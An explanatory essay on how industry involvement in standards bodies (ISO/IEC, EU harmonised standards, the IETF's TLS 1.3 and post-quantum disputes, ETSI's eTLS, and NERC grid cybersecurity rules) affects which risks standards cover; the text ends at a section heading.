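# How industry participation in voluntary standards shapes which AI risks get addressed

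## How voluntary standards are written and how they acquire legal force

A voluntary standard is a published specification, framework or benchmark that nobody has to follow unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Standards fix the dimensions of a shipping container and the way a browser encrypts a password. A growing number deal with artificial intelligence, including how a developer should assess a system's risks, which tests the system should pass and what records the company should keep. Committees and consortia, rather than governments, write most of these standards, and companies that build or sell AI supply much of the expertise and staff time.

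People who apply a standard look for the harms it lists, so a company can follow the standard fully and never examine a risk that the drafters left out. Each type of harm that a standard names, such as privacy loss or cyberattack, is a risk category. A standard's scope is the set of systems, organisations and harms to which it applies. Critics suspect that companies keep inconvenient risks out of standards, while defenders of industry participation reply that nobody else knows enough to write them. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how standards are drafted.

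### Kinds of standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law that governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use. Under that definition, a framework from a US government agency or a test from an industry consortium is not a standard, however many companies use it. Everyday usage is looser and covers at least five kinds of document.

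| Kind | What the text lays down | What a user can point to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | Properties or behaviour of a product, process or service | A product that passes the tests or works with other products | TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic |
| Management-system standard | How an organisation sets policies, assigns roles and reviews its own work | An auditor's certificate for the organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |
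| Risk framework | A vocabulary and a set of activities for finding and handling risks | Usually the organisation's own account of what it did | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
| Benchmark | Test items and a scoring rule | A score or grade | AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots |
| Code of practice | Commitments that signatories undertake to keep | A signature and the records behind it | The EU code for general-purpose AI |

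A document's type limits how it can address a risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are two Geneva bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The latest edition of their joint directives for committee work (ISO/IEC, 2026) forbids management-system standards from containing product specifications, test methods or performance levels. Such a standard can therefore require a company to consider a harm that no one knows how to test for, but it cannot set an acceptable level of that harm. A benchmark, by contrast, can set a pass mark, but only for harms that its developers can turn into test items.

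### From proposal to publication

The ISO and IEC procedure is a useful example because it is unusually explicit. ISO alone has more than 250 active technical committees, and each national body decides which to join. Those that join as participating members, or P-members, vote on the committee's work. Companies do not vote themselves but act through their national body, which nominates their engineers as experts and decides how the country will vote.

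In a hypothetical case, a national body wants an international standard for testing chatbots, and its draft scope lists security and privacy failures. A consumer organisation wants to add manipulation of users.

The best time to ask for a risk to be covered is before any committee has met, because the proposer writes the scope, supplies a first draft or outline, and nominates the project leader. New work can be proposed by national bodies, committees, their secretariats, the central management of ISO or IEC, and outside organisations with "category A" liaison status. Anyone else has to persuade one of these. The proposer must make a "substantial case for the market relevance" of the work, and can choose whether to add any of the suggested arguments about economic, societal and environmental benefits. This puts a harm that no buyer asks about at a disadvantage, although no rule excludes it.

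The committee then votes, normally over twelve weeks. To pass, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting. Four or five of those in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts, so a proposal with wide support still fails if too few members do so.

A working group then writes the text. National bodies and liaison organisations appoint its members, who mostly serve in a personal capacity and not as delegates, and ISO and IEC recommend keeping the group reasonably small. If the scope already leaves room for manipulation, this is the easiest stage at which to add a clause about it. If it does not, the committee has to confirm any widening of the scope by a two-thirds vote. Significant technical changes need the same vote, so a drastic cut would too. Smaller cuts are easier to make during ordinary drafting. An expert who narrows a definition, or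 replaces "shall" (a requirement) with "should" (a recommendation), may greatly weaken the standard's treatment of a risk category.

The group's text goes to the committee as a committee draft, usually for eight weeks of comment. The chair can skip this round if the experts already agree. In the enquiry stage that follows, every national body has twelve weeks to vote, whether or not it sits on the committee. According to ISO, national members circulate the draft as widely as they can at home and base their vote on the comments they receive. The draft is approved if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 24 P-members and 16 other countries vote, at least 16 P-members must vote in favour and no more than ten of the forty votes can be negative.

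A country's negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, and a country may not vote yes on condition that the committee makes a change. A country that objects in principle, for example because the standard ignores how chatbots affect lonely people, must put that objection in a technical comment for its negative vote to count. People who write specifications for a living find it easier to put objections in this form.

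If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, a final draft goes out for a six-week vote with the same approval thresholds. No one can change the substance at this stage, so a country that still wants the standard to cover manipulation can only vote against the whole standard.

Delay can also lead a committee to drop a risk from a standard. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A participant who insists on including a contested risk category could therefore get the whole project cancelled, which gives the others a reason to drop the category as the deadline approaches. A committee that cannot settle its technical disputes in time may publish a lesser document, which ISO and IEC also call a Technical Specification, and return to the full standard later.

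### Consensus, and who decides that it exists

Between ballots, committees work by consensus. ISO/IEC define this as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the concerned interests. The committee must also try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it need not reach unanimity.

The directives let the committee's leadership decide, case by case, whose interests are "important". A chair who concludes that an objector does not represent an important interest records the objection and carries on. If the chair accepts that there is sustained opposition, the directives require only a good-faith attempt to resolve it, and the project can continue if that attempt fails. The objector can appeal, but nobody has a formal veto. A group of large manufacturers still probably has more power to slow a committee than one consumer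 representative with the same right to a hearing, because the finished standard would have few users without the manufacturers.

Consortia, the membership associations that companies set up to write standards outside the formal system, have more freedom than formal bodies over whom they admit. The *Consortium Standards Bulletin*, a newsletter on standard-setting, noted in April 2006 that formal bodies define an open standard partly by every stakeholder's right to participate. It found no agreement across the field on whether a standards body must include all affected groups, let alone recruit them.

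### Who pays

Standards bodies do not pay the people who write their standards. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), most of these people are volunteers, and the price of a published standard goes towards meetings, minutes, ballots and secretariats. Engineers who volunteer usually do so on their employer's time. ISO Focus+ (2010), ISO's own magazine, estimated that developing one international standard costs a company about 10,000 Swiss francs and said the benefits were far larger. The estimate may be low, because the magazine was arguing for participation. A company pays this cost for standards that affect its products and can hope to recover it through market share or lower costs. A consumer group that wants to follow dozens of committees would face costs for each one and has no product sales through which to recover them.

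Under Article 5 of the European Union regulation, the European standards bodies must "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups, a much weaker duty than giving them votes. The European Commission also funds organisations that represent these groups. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it listed average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers their work on all European standards, including those for AI. The Commission conceded that these organisations still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works.

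Industry does not have a single interest. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other business associations also signed, calls for stronger representation of small firms. Industry can also be a minority at standards meetings. The Pacific Institute (2013), a research organisation, counted attendance at international meetings of ISO's environmental management committee and found that industry made up one third. Consultants, registrars (the firms that issue certificates) and staff of standards bodies made up almost 40 per cent, while government and civil society were underrepresented. The count is old and covers only one committee, but it draws attention to people who earn their living from audits. Arguments about corporate influence tend to overlook this group, which has its own reasons to prefer requirements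 an auditor can check.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

The most direct way to give a voluntary standard legal force is to name it in a statute, which the World Bank notes can make it mandatory. The European Union has used a less direct method since 1985. Its product laws state only "essential requirements", and standards supply the detail. The European Commission asks one of three European bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) for a standard and sets out what it must contain. If the body accepts, its committees draft the text, and only national standards organisations decide whether to adopt it. The Commission then checks the standard against the request and the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements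 it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

Companies can prove compliance by other means, but few would choose to because they would have to build the whole argument themselves. The EU's Court of Justice therefore held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose them on request. The European Commission interprets both rulings as applying only to standards whose references have been published in the Official Journal. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn who removed a risk from a standard and why.

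How far the Commission controls the content of standards is disputed, and its own letters give different accounts. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce and could only decide whether to endorse a finished standard. A year later, answering the Ombudsman about the AI Act's standards, it accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" at every stage, but maintained that it may not interfere in technical substance as long as the text fits the law. On either account, the Commission has most control over risk categories at the start, when it writes the request, and at the end, when it can refuse the reference. But refusal leaves companies with legal duties and no agreed way to show that they have met them.

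In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time it takes to set a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute, and clarify when it may use "common specifications", a fallback for cases where no full standard is ready. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty over the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform.

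American legislatures more often use safe harbours, which protect a company from liability, or give it a defence, if it follows a named standard. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. Some state AI laws contain similar clauses.

Buyers can make a standard binding without legislation. The US National Academies observed that a large manufacturer's procurement specifications are as mandatory for its suppliers as a government's. Governments are also large buyers. Public procurement amounts to around 15 per cent of EU GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* of September 2026. Card networks such as Visa also require shops by contract to follow a data security standard if they take cards. A council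 founded by the networks maintains that standard.

Finally, standards can acquire legal force through the courts. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and lawyers on both sides will cite the trade's standards as evidence. In common-law countries, that evidence is rarely conclusive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners equipped their boats with radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt available precautions.

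The way a standard acquires legal force affects what happens when it omits a risk. A presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so the company still owes the rest of its legal duties but lacks a convenient way to prove it has met them. Under a safe harbour, depending on its wording, a company that followed the framework may have a defence even for a harm the framework does not mention. Under a contract, the supplier owes what the buyer asked for. In a negligence case, the omission helps the defendant but is not decisive.

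### Influence and expertise

Political scientists have long doubted that committees of this sort simply find the best technical answer. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, starts from the fact that international standards have winners and losers, because a firm whose product already matches the new text pays nothing while its rival pays to convert. The book covers ISO, IEC and international accounting rules. In its account, influence goes to those who learn early what is on the agenda and whose national standards system lets them present a single position. The drafting rules make this plausible, because whoever writes the proposal writes its scope, and anyone who joins later needs the support of two-thirds of the committee to widen it.

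Influence alone does not amount to capture, which means steering rules away from the public interest and towards the interests of the firms they govern. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. It asks for a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and did something capable of causing it. This test was designed with government agencies in mind and fits standards committees a little awkwardly, since firms attend those openly to defend their interests. It is still useful, because it shows that capture cannot be established just by pointing out that a committee was full of company engineers and that its standard omits a risk.

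In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that well-resourced participants can gain control of a rule by producing more information than anyone else can process. Regulators have to deal with all of it, and groups with small staffs give up. The same could happen in an ISO committee, which must respond to every comment it receives. A company that filed three hundred comments could determine how the committee spent its year, even if every comment was sensible.

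The counterargument is that firms bring practitioner knowledge, learned by building, running and defending systems, that regulators cannot get elsewhere. A power company's engineers, for example, know which of their older controllers will crash if a security scanner probes them, and a rule written without those engineers might cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. The European Commission relied on this argument when Corporate Europe Observatory asked it to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to standards committees. It answered that such rules would shut out the companies that provide AI systems and with them "much needed technical industry expertise". Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, describe the EU's position as a dilemma. The EU has strong incentives to hand detailed rulemaking to private bodies, yet the details are too political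 to leave to them. It has a range of tactics for taking back control, but using them may damage the legitimacy of the system it depends on.

Attendance lists are not enough to tell which of these views is right, because companies would attend under either. The content of their amendments is better evidence. If firms mainly supply knowledge, their amendments should correct errors that independent experts also recognise, and should sometimes add risks that are expensive for the firms to address. If firms mainly protect themselves, they should tend to remove the risks that would cost them the most to address.

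### Four questions and three explanations

Comparing an encryption protocol with a chatbot benchmark requires asking the same questions about both. Who took part, and who paid for them to be there? Which risks were included, and at what stage were others dropped? Does compliance mean a passed test, a certificate or a signature? What did practitioners know that the other participants did not?

When a standard omits a risk, the first explanation that comes to mind is commercial interest. This explanation is more plausible if addressing the risk would have cost the participating firms money, and if the record shows that they argued against addressing it when others had workable text to offer.

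The risk may instead be hard to measure, meaning that no agreed test for it gives repeatable results. Under the checklist for European harmonised standards, for instance, tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Even drafters with no commercial stake would struggle to write such tests for manipulation or damage to democratic debate. If that is why these risks are missing, they should also be missing from standards that governments or academics wrote.

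Government politics is a third possible reason that standards omit some risks. Ministries and agencies commission standards, fund them, and set their limits in requests and mandates. If a risk is dropped after an election, or was never in the government's request, its absence can be explained without assuming that companies conspired to exclude it.

These causes can reinforce one another. Turning a vague worry into a repeatable test takes research, and in AI, companies with products to sell often fund that research. A harm may therefore be hard to measure today partly because no firm had a reason to fund the research.

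## Internet encryption: the banks' request to weaken TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, and between many machines inside companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains it, has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The group's chairs decide when it has reached "rough consensus", which is looser than the consensus ISO committees seek. Between 2016 and 2018, American financial firms asked the TLS group to preserve a way of reading encrypted traffic on their own networks. The group refused, and the European standards body ETSI published a specification that does roughly what the firms wanted.

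### Forward secrecy

A website that uses TLS holds a long-term private key, which proves its identity. In older versions of TLS, the same key could also protect the contents of a session. Under a method called RSA key exchange, the browser generates a secret, encrypts it with the website's public key and sends it to the site. Both sides derive the session's encryption keys from that secret, and anyone else who has the private key can do the same.

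If a bank uses RSA key exchange, a thief who records a customer's sessions in January and steals the bank's private key in June can decrypt the recordings and read the passwords, balances and payments in them. The alternative is ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which each side generates a new key pair for each connection and deletes it afterwards. The bank's long-term key then only proves its identity, so a thief who steals it can impersonate the bank until somebody notices, but cannot read the earlier recordings. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

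TLS 1.2, published in 2008, allowed both methods. The group writing TLS 1.3 agreed in 2014 to drop RSA key exchange. *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* (Ermert, 2018) traces the overhaul partly to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance.

### What the banks asked for

The banks objected two years after that decision. On 22 September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the mailing list on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of a trade association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Banks encrypt traffic inside their own networks as well as outside. To inspect it, they gave copies of their servers' RSA keys to monitoring devices, which decrypted a copy of the traffic without disturbing the original. Under TLS 1.3 those devices could no longer read that traffic.

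Kennedy's letter is a good example of practitioner knowledge. Banks used decryption to detect intruders and fraud, and to follow a failed transaction through layers of servers. The law also required them to keep readable records of what brokers and some other employees wrote. Kennedy objected to each alternative. Monitoring software could run on employees' computers, but the employees being supervised control those computers. Servers could export the key to every session, but on a busy server nobody knows in advance which session will matter. Proxies that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic add delay and can fail. Kennedy asked the group to postpone its final review until it had added a workable solution to the standard.

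The replies were not very sympathetic. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, in the thread *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016), suggested that if forward secrecy was the problem, the banks should not use it. In practice that meant staying on TLS 1.2, and Kennedy had already predicted that security flaws, browser makers or regulators would eventually force firms off it. Rich Salz pointed out that network operators had always been free to join the list. But one practitioner from another industry shared the banks' complaint, writing that their organisation had not wanted to spend millions on debugging networks and had "learned the hard way" that it needed them.

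A year later, Adam Caudill countered in *Publication of draft-rhrd-tls-tls13-visibility-00* (2017) that some extremely large enterprises already required forward secrecy on their networks and managed well because they had invested early. If so, much of the dispute was about the cost of replacing equipment. Russ Housley, a former IETF chair who was consulting for the financial firms, told Ermert that the change would "cost millions". That is not much for the largest US banks, though Housley may have meant millions per firm.

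### Two compromises

In *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2016) proposed that a server could keep the new key exchange but use the same Diffie-Hellman key for every connection. The firm would install a copy of that key in each monitoring device. Yoav Nir (2016) noted that TLS 1.3 already allowed a server to do this and asked what the proponents wanted beyond a document describing it. They probably wanted the IETF's approval, which would make it easier to buy products that worked this way. Green, Droms and colleagues (2017), including Housley, revised the draft the following July and changed its intended status from "informational" to "standards track".

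Critics objected that the client, the browser or other program connecting to the server, had no say in the arrangement. The group never adopted the draft, which expired in January 2018. Housley and Droms (2017) tried to meet the objection in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* by requiring both client and server to agree before a third party could read the session.

By then the two sides disagreed even about whether to keep discussing the proposal. Stephen Farrell, a computer scientist in Dublin, objected to giving the revised opt-in draft any time at the IETF's March 2018 meeting in London. In the thread *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018), Farrell recalled "a very clear lack of consensus" for such work at an earlier meeting in Prague. The chairs replied that the Prague meeting had not agreed to stop discussing it either.

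The IETF's minutes of the London meeting (2018) record several technical objections. Farrell wanted a formal security analysis before adoption, while the proposers offered to do one as the work proceeded. Daniel Kahn Gillmor asked whether a client could know who received the key, and the proposers conceded they would have to revisit this. Ben Schwartz noted that anyone who broke into the monitoring system could read everything that crossed the network. Ted Hardie, who chaired the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior oversight body, warned that governments might order operators to hand over keys.

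The chairs then called for a hum, in which people hum for or against a proposal and the chairs judge the result by ear. According to Ermert, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the surveillance agency GCHQ, hummed loudly in favour. The chairs found "no consensus to adopt". TLS 1.3 received final approval the next day without the option.

### ETSI publishes a variant

After the hum, Housley said that the financial industry could seek a standard elsewhere, for example at ETSI. ETSI's cybersecurity committee had been working on related ideas since at least the previous year. In July 2017 the IETF (2017) had complained that one of them, "mcTLS", borrowed the name of the IETF's protocol, TLS. ETSI had replied that it did not plan to use that name for its own work.

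In October 2018 ETSI published "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, which its announcement described as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI 2018). Belyavsky (2018) pointed out two differences from TLS 1.3 in a post to a cryptography mailing list, *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*. An eTLS server uses a static key pair, as in Green's draft, and its certificate carries a notice that eTLS is in use. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to such a server without modification, so users will not know they are using eTLS unless the browser's makers program it to look for the notice. The committee justified eTLS in ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) by arguing that companies unable to inspect TLS 1.3 might block it and push their users back to older, weaker protocols.

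The IETF's two security directors wrote to ETSI that December. They again complained mainly about the name, but added that a static key "suffices to violate the design and operational assumptions of TLS 1.3". Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients reject static DH*, proposed that clients should refuse to connect to servers that used one. Farrell (2018) called ETSI "easily open to capture" and accused it of taking up proposals that the IETF had rejected as insecure. In March 2019 ETSI renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security but kept the static key.

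ETSI had also asked NIST to delay its TLS guidance and recommend eTLS, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation critique that Boing Boing republished. But in November 2026 NIST (2026) announced that its next revision would deprecate or disallow both RSA and static key exchange in TLS 1.2. Kennedy's prediction about the old version was therefore right, at least for systems that follow NIST.

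### What other practitioners contributed

Browser makers also contributed measurements that only a company with a very large number of browsers in use could have made properly. When the makers of Chrome and Firefox tested late drafts of TLS 1.3 on real users, some connections failed even though both ends supported the new version. Firewalls and proxies along the way were dropping traffic that did not look like TLS 1.2. The group responded by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. The new protocol puts the old version number in the usual field and the real one in an extension, and its opening messages can imitate a resumed TLS 1.2 session, including a dummy message.

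Academics also checked the drafts by building mathematical models of them and using software to search for attacks before the standard was published. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found that a proposed way for clients to prove their identity would have let an attacker impersonate them, and the group changed the design. This is why Farrell asked for a formal analysis of the opt-in draft.

The group was therefore willing to work around network equipment when doing so left the encryption as strong as before, but the banks' proposals would have weakened it. Makers of security equipment shared some of the banks' concerns. A year after the London meeting, Andreasen, Cam-Winget and Wang of Cisco, which sells inspection tools, were still documenting the effects on such tools in *TLS 1.3 Impact on Network-Based Security* (2019).

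### Whether the rules explain the two outcomes

The banks seem to have lost at the IETF because privacy-minded engineers could walk in and object, which they could not do at ETSI, where the banks won. ETSI's members are organisations that pay fees, many of them companies, and one of its technical committees can approve a specification of this kind by itself. Housley's remark about ETSI also shows that the proponents saw standards bodies as alternatives to one another. On the evening of the hum, Tony Rutkowski wrote in the thread *the IETF participant choice* (2018) that the IETF had turned down "countless other similar initiatives".

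But the two bodies received somewhat different requests. The firms asked the IETF to put the mechanism into TLS itself, or at least into an official extension, late in a project whose participants had settled the question in 2014. ETSI only had to publish a separate profile that nobody was obliged to use, which would have been easier to get through almost any committee. ETSI also has no public archive comparable to the IETF's mailing lists, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone on its committee argued against the static key. The IETF's openness helped both sides, since it also gave the banks, their consultant and a British intelligence agency a hearing. The need for rough consensus stopped them, because it allows a large and stubborn minority to block new work.

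The ETSI result is also hard to describe simply as capture. Its industrial purpose was explicit, and static keys weaken protection against theft and surveillance. But banks monitor their networks partly to catch intruders and to meet legal duties that protect investors. The firms wanted the standard to give these risks more weight, and the IETF's participants thought this would sacrifice too much forward secrecy. The case is good evidence that firms refused by one standards body can get a similar text from another, but weaker evidence that membership rules were the reason.

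### The post-quantum dispute

A more recent dispute in the same working group is a useful comparison because the formal rules were much the same. Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman now usually relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, and an attacker can record traffic today hoping to decrypt it later. ML-KEM, a method that NIST standardised in 2024, is designed to resist such attacks but has been tested for less time. A "hybrid" key exchange combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both. The IETF's steering group approved a hybrid specification for TLS in June 2026. The dispute is about whether to publish a second specification that uses ML-KEM alone, known as "pure" ML-KEM.

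Opponents see little reason to remove a layer of protection. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, wrote that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and under a millisecond of computing time. Dukhovni (2026) replied that publication would only give a stable description to people who had chosen the pure version, without recommending it. Some government procurement rules, including the US National Security Agency's, prescribe that version. John Mattsson of Ericsson gave a more practical reason for the pure version, similar to the browser makers' problem. Some network equipment drops a connection if the opening message does not fit in one packet, and the smallest pure version, at 800 bytes, often fits where the standard 1,216-byte hybrid does not. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare replied that on the public web, even the smallest pure version makes the message too large for one packet.

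In April 2025, the chairs declared consensus to adopt the pure draft as a working document. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein unsuccessfully challenged that ruling in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). One of the group's three chairs had written the draft and recused herself, so the other two made the decisions.

The chairs asked the group three times whether it wanted to publish the draft. In December 2025, Salowey (2025) announced for the chairs in *WG Last Call* that the draft did not have consensus. The largest number of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, many others wanted changes, and a few wanted no document at all. The second call, in February 2026, also failed. Bernstein went through hundreds of unstructured emails to count the positions taken in that call, and published the count in April. In June, Salowey (2026) opened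 a third call, citing stronger wording in favour of hybrids, a new ban on reusing keys across connections, and requests from other standards bodies for a text they could refer to.

Both sides tried to recruit supporters. In March, Apon (2026) told the list that many vendors who wanted a pure option had not been taking part, and promised to alert them. On his site, Bernstein accused the NSA of "packing the room" (cr.yp.to, 2026), noting that one of its employees had first posted to the list the day after the third call opened. On the same page, he urged readers to join the list and respond. Gutmann (2026) thought both sides had tried to stack what was effectively a vote.

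On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise (Ivezic, 2026, *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*). Within hours, a European Commission official asked how they had counted. Salowey answered that no specific threshold defines rough consensus and that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, considers the outcome defensible but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without showing how they chose the people it covered. That criticism seems fair. Discounting newcomers is a reasonable defence against recruitment campaigns, but nobody outside can check the count when the chairs themselves decided whose views to include.

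Strong opposition stopped the banks' draft in 2018, but in 2026 it delayed the pure ML-KEM draft by about seven months. The later draft had more support, and nobody had shown ML-KEM to be broken. Persistence also mattered. Bernstein observed in *NSA and IETF, part 8* (2026) that no rule limits the number of last calls, which favours a proposal whose supporters can keep asking. Open membership and rough consensus give the chairs considerable discretion over whose opinion counts and when to ask again.

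The steering group opened a final IETF-wide comment period on 30 July. A security reviewer, Melnikov (2026), judged the draft ready on 12 August. Comments closed the next day, leaving the decision to the steering group. On 14 August, Bernstein argued in *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) that the chairs had acted on their own opinion of the draft instead of judging the working group's opinion.

US agencies have since announced that AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Latacora, a security consultancy, inferred in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) that the findings probably concern common elliptic curves. If Latacora is right, the older half of the hybrid offers less protection than the hybrid's defenders assumed. But the news also supports their reason for wanting two methods, which was that a trusted method can turn out to be weak.

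## Power-grid cybersecurity: utilities deciding which assets count as critical

The IETF could reject the banks' request, but it could not make anyone use TLS 1.3. North American electricity companies also draft many of their own security standards, but in the United States these become binding once the federal regulator approves them, and companies that break them risk fines. These Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are not voluntary, but they are useful here because the effect of industry drafting on their scope can be measured. Under the first binding version, each company decided which of its facilities the rules covered. A later version replaced that judgement with fixed thresholds, and an industry survey estimated how much this changed the rules' coverage.

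### How an industry draft becomes binding

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as a council in 1968. It adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard in 2003 and replaced it with eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in June 2006. By then Congress had added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. This section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce mandatory standards for the grid, and FERC chose NERC.

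Most members of NERC's drafting teams come from the industry. For most of the period described here, a draft needed two-thirds of a weighted vote across ten segments, which included generators, transmission owners, large customers and government agencies. NERC's board then adopted the text and sent it to FERC. FERC can approve a standard, return it, or order NERC to produce one on a specific matter, but it cannot write standards itself. In September 2025, for example, FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025) gave NERC 18 months to submit standards that close gaps in supply-chain security. FERC can therefore require that standards cover a risk, but the industry first proposes how far the coverage should go.

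### How a company set its own scope

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) made all eight cybersecurity standards binding. The first, CIP-002, determined how far the other seven applied to each company.

The company first devised its own "risk-based" method for judging its power plants, substations and control centres, and used it to list its critical assets, meaning facilities whose loss or damage would affect the reliability or operability of the high-voltage grid. It then listed its critical cyber assets, the computers and network devices that were essential to running those facilities and reachable by dial-up or over certain kinds of network. The other seven standards, which covered matters such as network perimeters, background checks, software patches, incident reports and recovery plans, applied almost entirely to this second list. Management-system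 standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 also let organisations choose their own controls, but under the grid standards a company's choices could remove nearly all its duties at once.

Suppose a company owns a single 600-megawatt (MW) gas plant in a region that keeps 1,200 MW of spare capacity ready in case its largest unit fails. The company counts a plant as critical only if customers would lose power when it stopped. The reserve is twice the size of this plant, so the company lists no critical assets. Only critical assets can have critical cyber assets, so the plant's control system doesn't qualify, even if a technician can reach it from home by modem. Once a senior manager signs the empty list, the duties to guard the network, vet staff, install patches and plan for recovery do not apply.

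Suppose five companies in the region each own such a plant, all with the same model of controller. Each company can correctly report that the grid would survive without its plant. But an attacker who found one flaw in the controller might shut down all five and remove 3,000 MW, two and a half times the reserve.

Before the rule was final, U.S. Power, which owned power plants, told FERC that, given New England's reserve margin, any plant owner there could logically assume that none of its plants was critical. FERC disagreed because a cyberattack can strike several facilities at once. It wrote that planning for one failure at a time would lead to the "nonsensical result" that no plant or substation needed protection. FERC still let each utility choose its own method for identifying critical assets, and told NERC to provide guidance on using those methods.

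### The Assante letter

On 7 April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey in which companies had reported their own compliance for the second half of 2008. Only 31 per cent of the companies that replied had identified a critical asset, and 23 per cent had identified a critical cyber asset (Assante 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). Assante was not very surprised by these totals, because most of the smaller companies registered with NERC owned nothing of high priority. He was more worried that 29 per cent of owners and operators of power plants, and just under 63 per cent of owners of transmission lines and substations, had identified at least one critical asset.

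Dale Peterson, a control-system security specialist, was blunter. In a post the same day, *Assante Throws Down the Gauntlet on CIP-002* (2009), he doubted that anyone could justify numbers that low. But the survey counted companies rather than facilities, so, as FERC (2009) pointed out in a letter, it gave a small company the same weight as a large one with many more generating units. The 29 per cent figure therefore does not show what share of the country's generating capacity was left out.

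Assante thought that engineers were applying to cyberattacks a way of thinking that worked well for ordinary breakdowns. They design the grid to survive the loss of any one large component, and sometimes of several, so few components look critical on their own. But an intruder could take control of every device in a substation, or in several substations, and operate them maliciously. Assante suspected that some companies had started with an empty list of critical assets and added to it. He recommended that they start with every asset on the list and rule out those that weren't critical.

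This explanation is more charitable than commercial interest, but the two are hard to separate because the familiar engineering method also produced the cheapest answer. Companies had some warning, since FERC had rejected single-failure reasoning in January 2008, before the survey period began. But NERC's guideline on identifying critical assets did not take effect until September 2009, five months after Assante's letter.

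The argument over outside review is somewhat better evidence of what companies wanted. In 2008 FERC ordered NERC to arrange for each company's list to be checked by someone with a view of the whole region, who could add assets but not remove them. NERC and many utilities had opposed this, arguing that ordinary audits would be enough, that reviewers lacked the expertise, and that collecting the lists in one place would create a guide for attackers. The last point is serious. But the industry was divided, and FirstEnergy, a large utility, called outside review crucial. More than three years later, FERC was still asking NERC for a review mechanism.

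### Fixed thresholds

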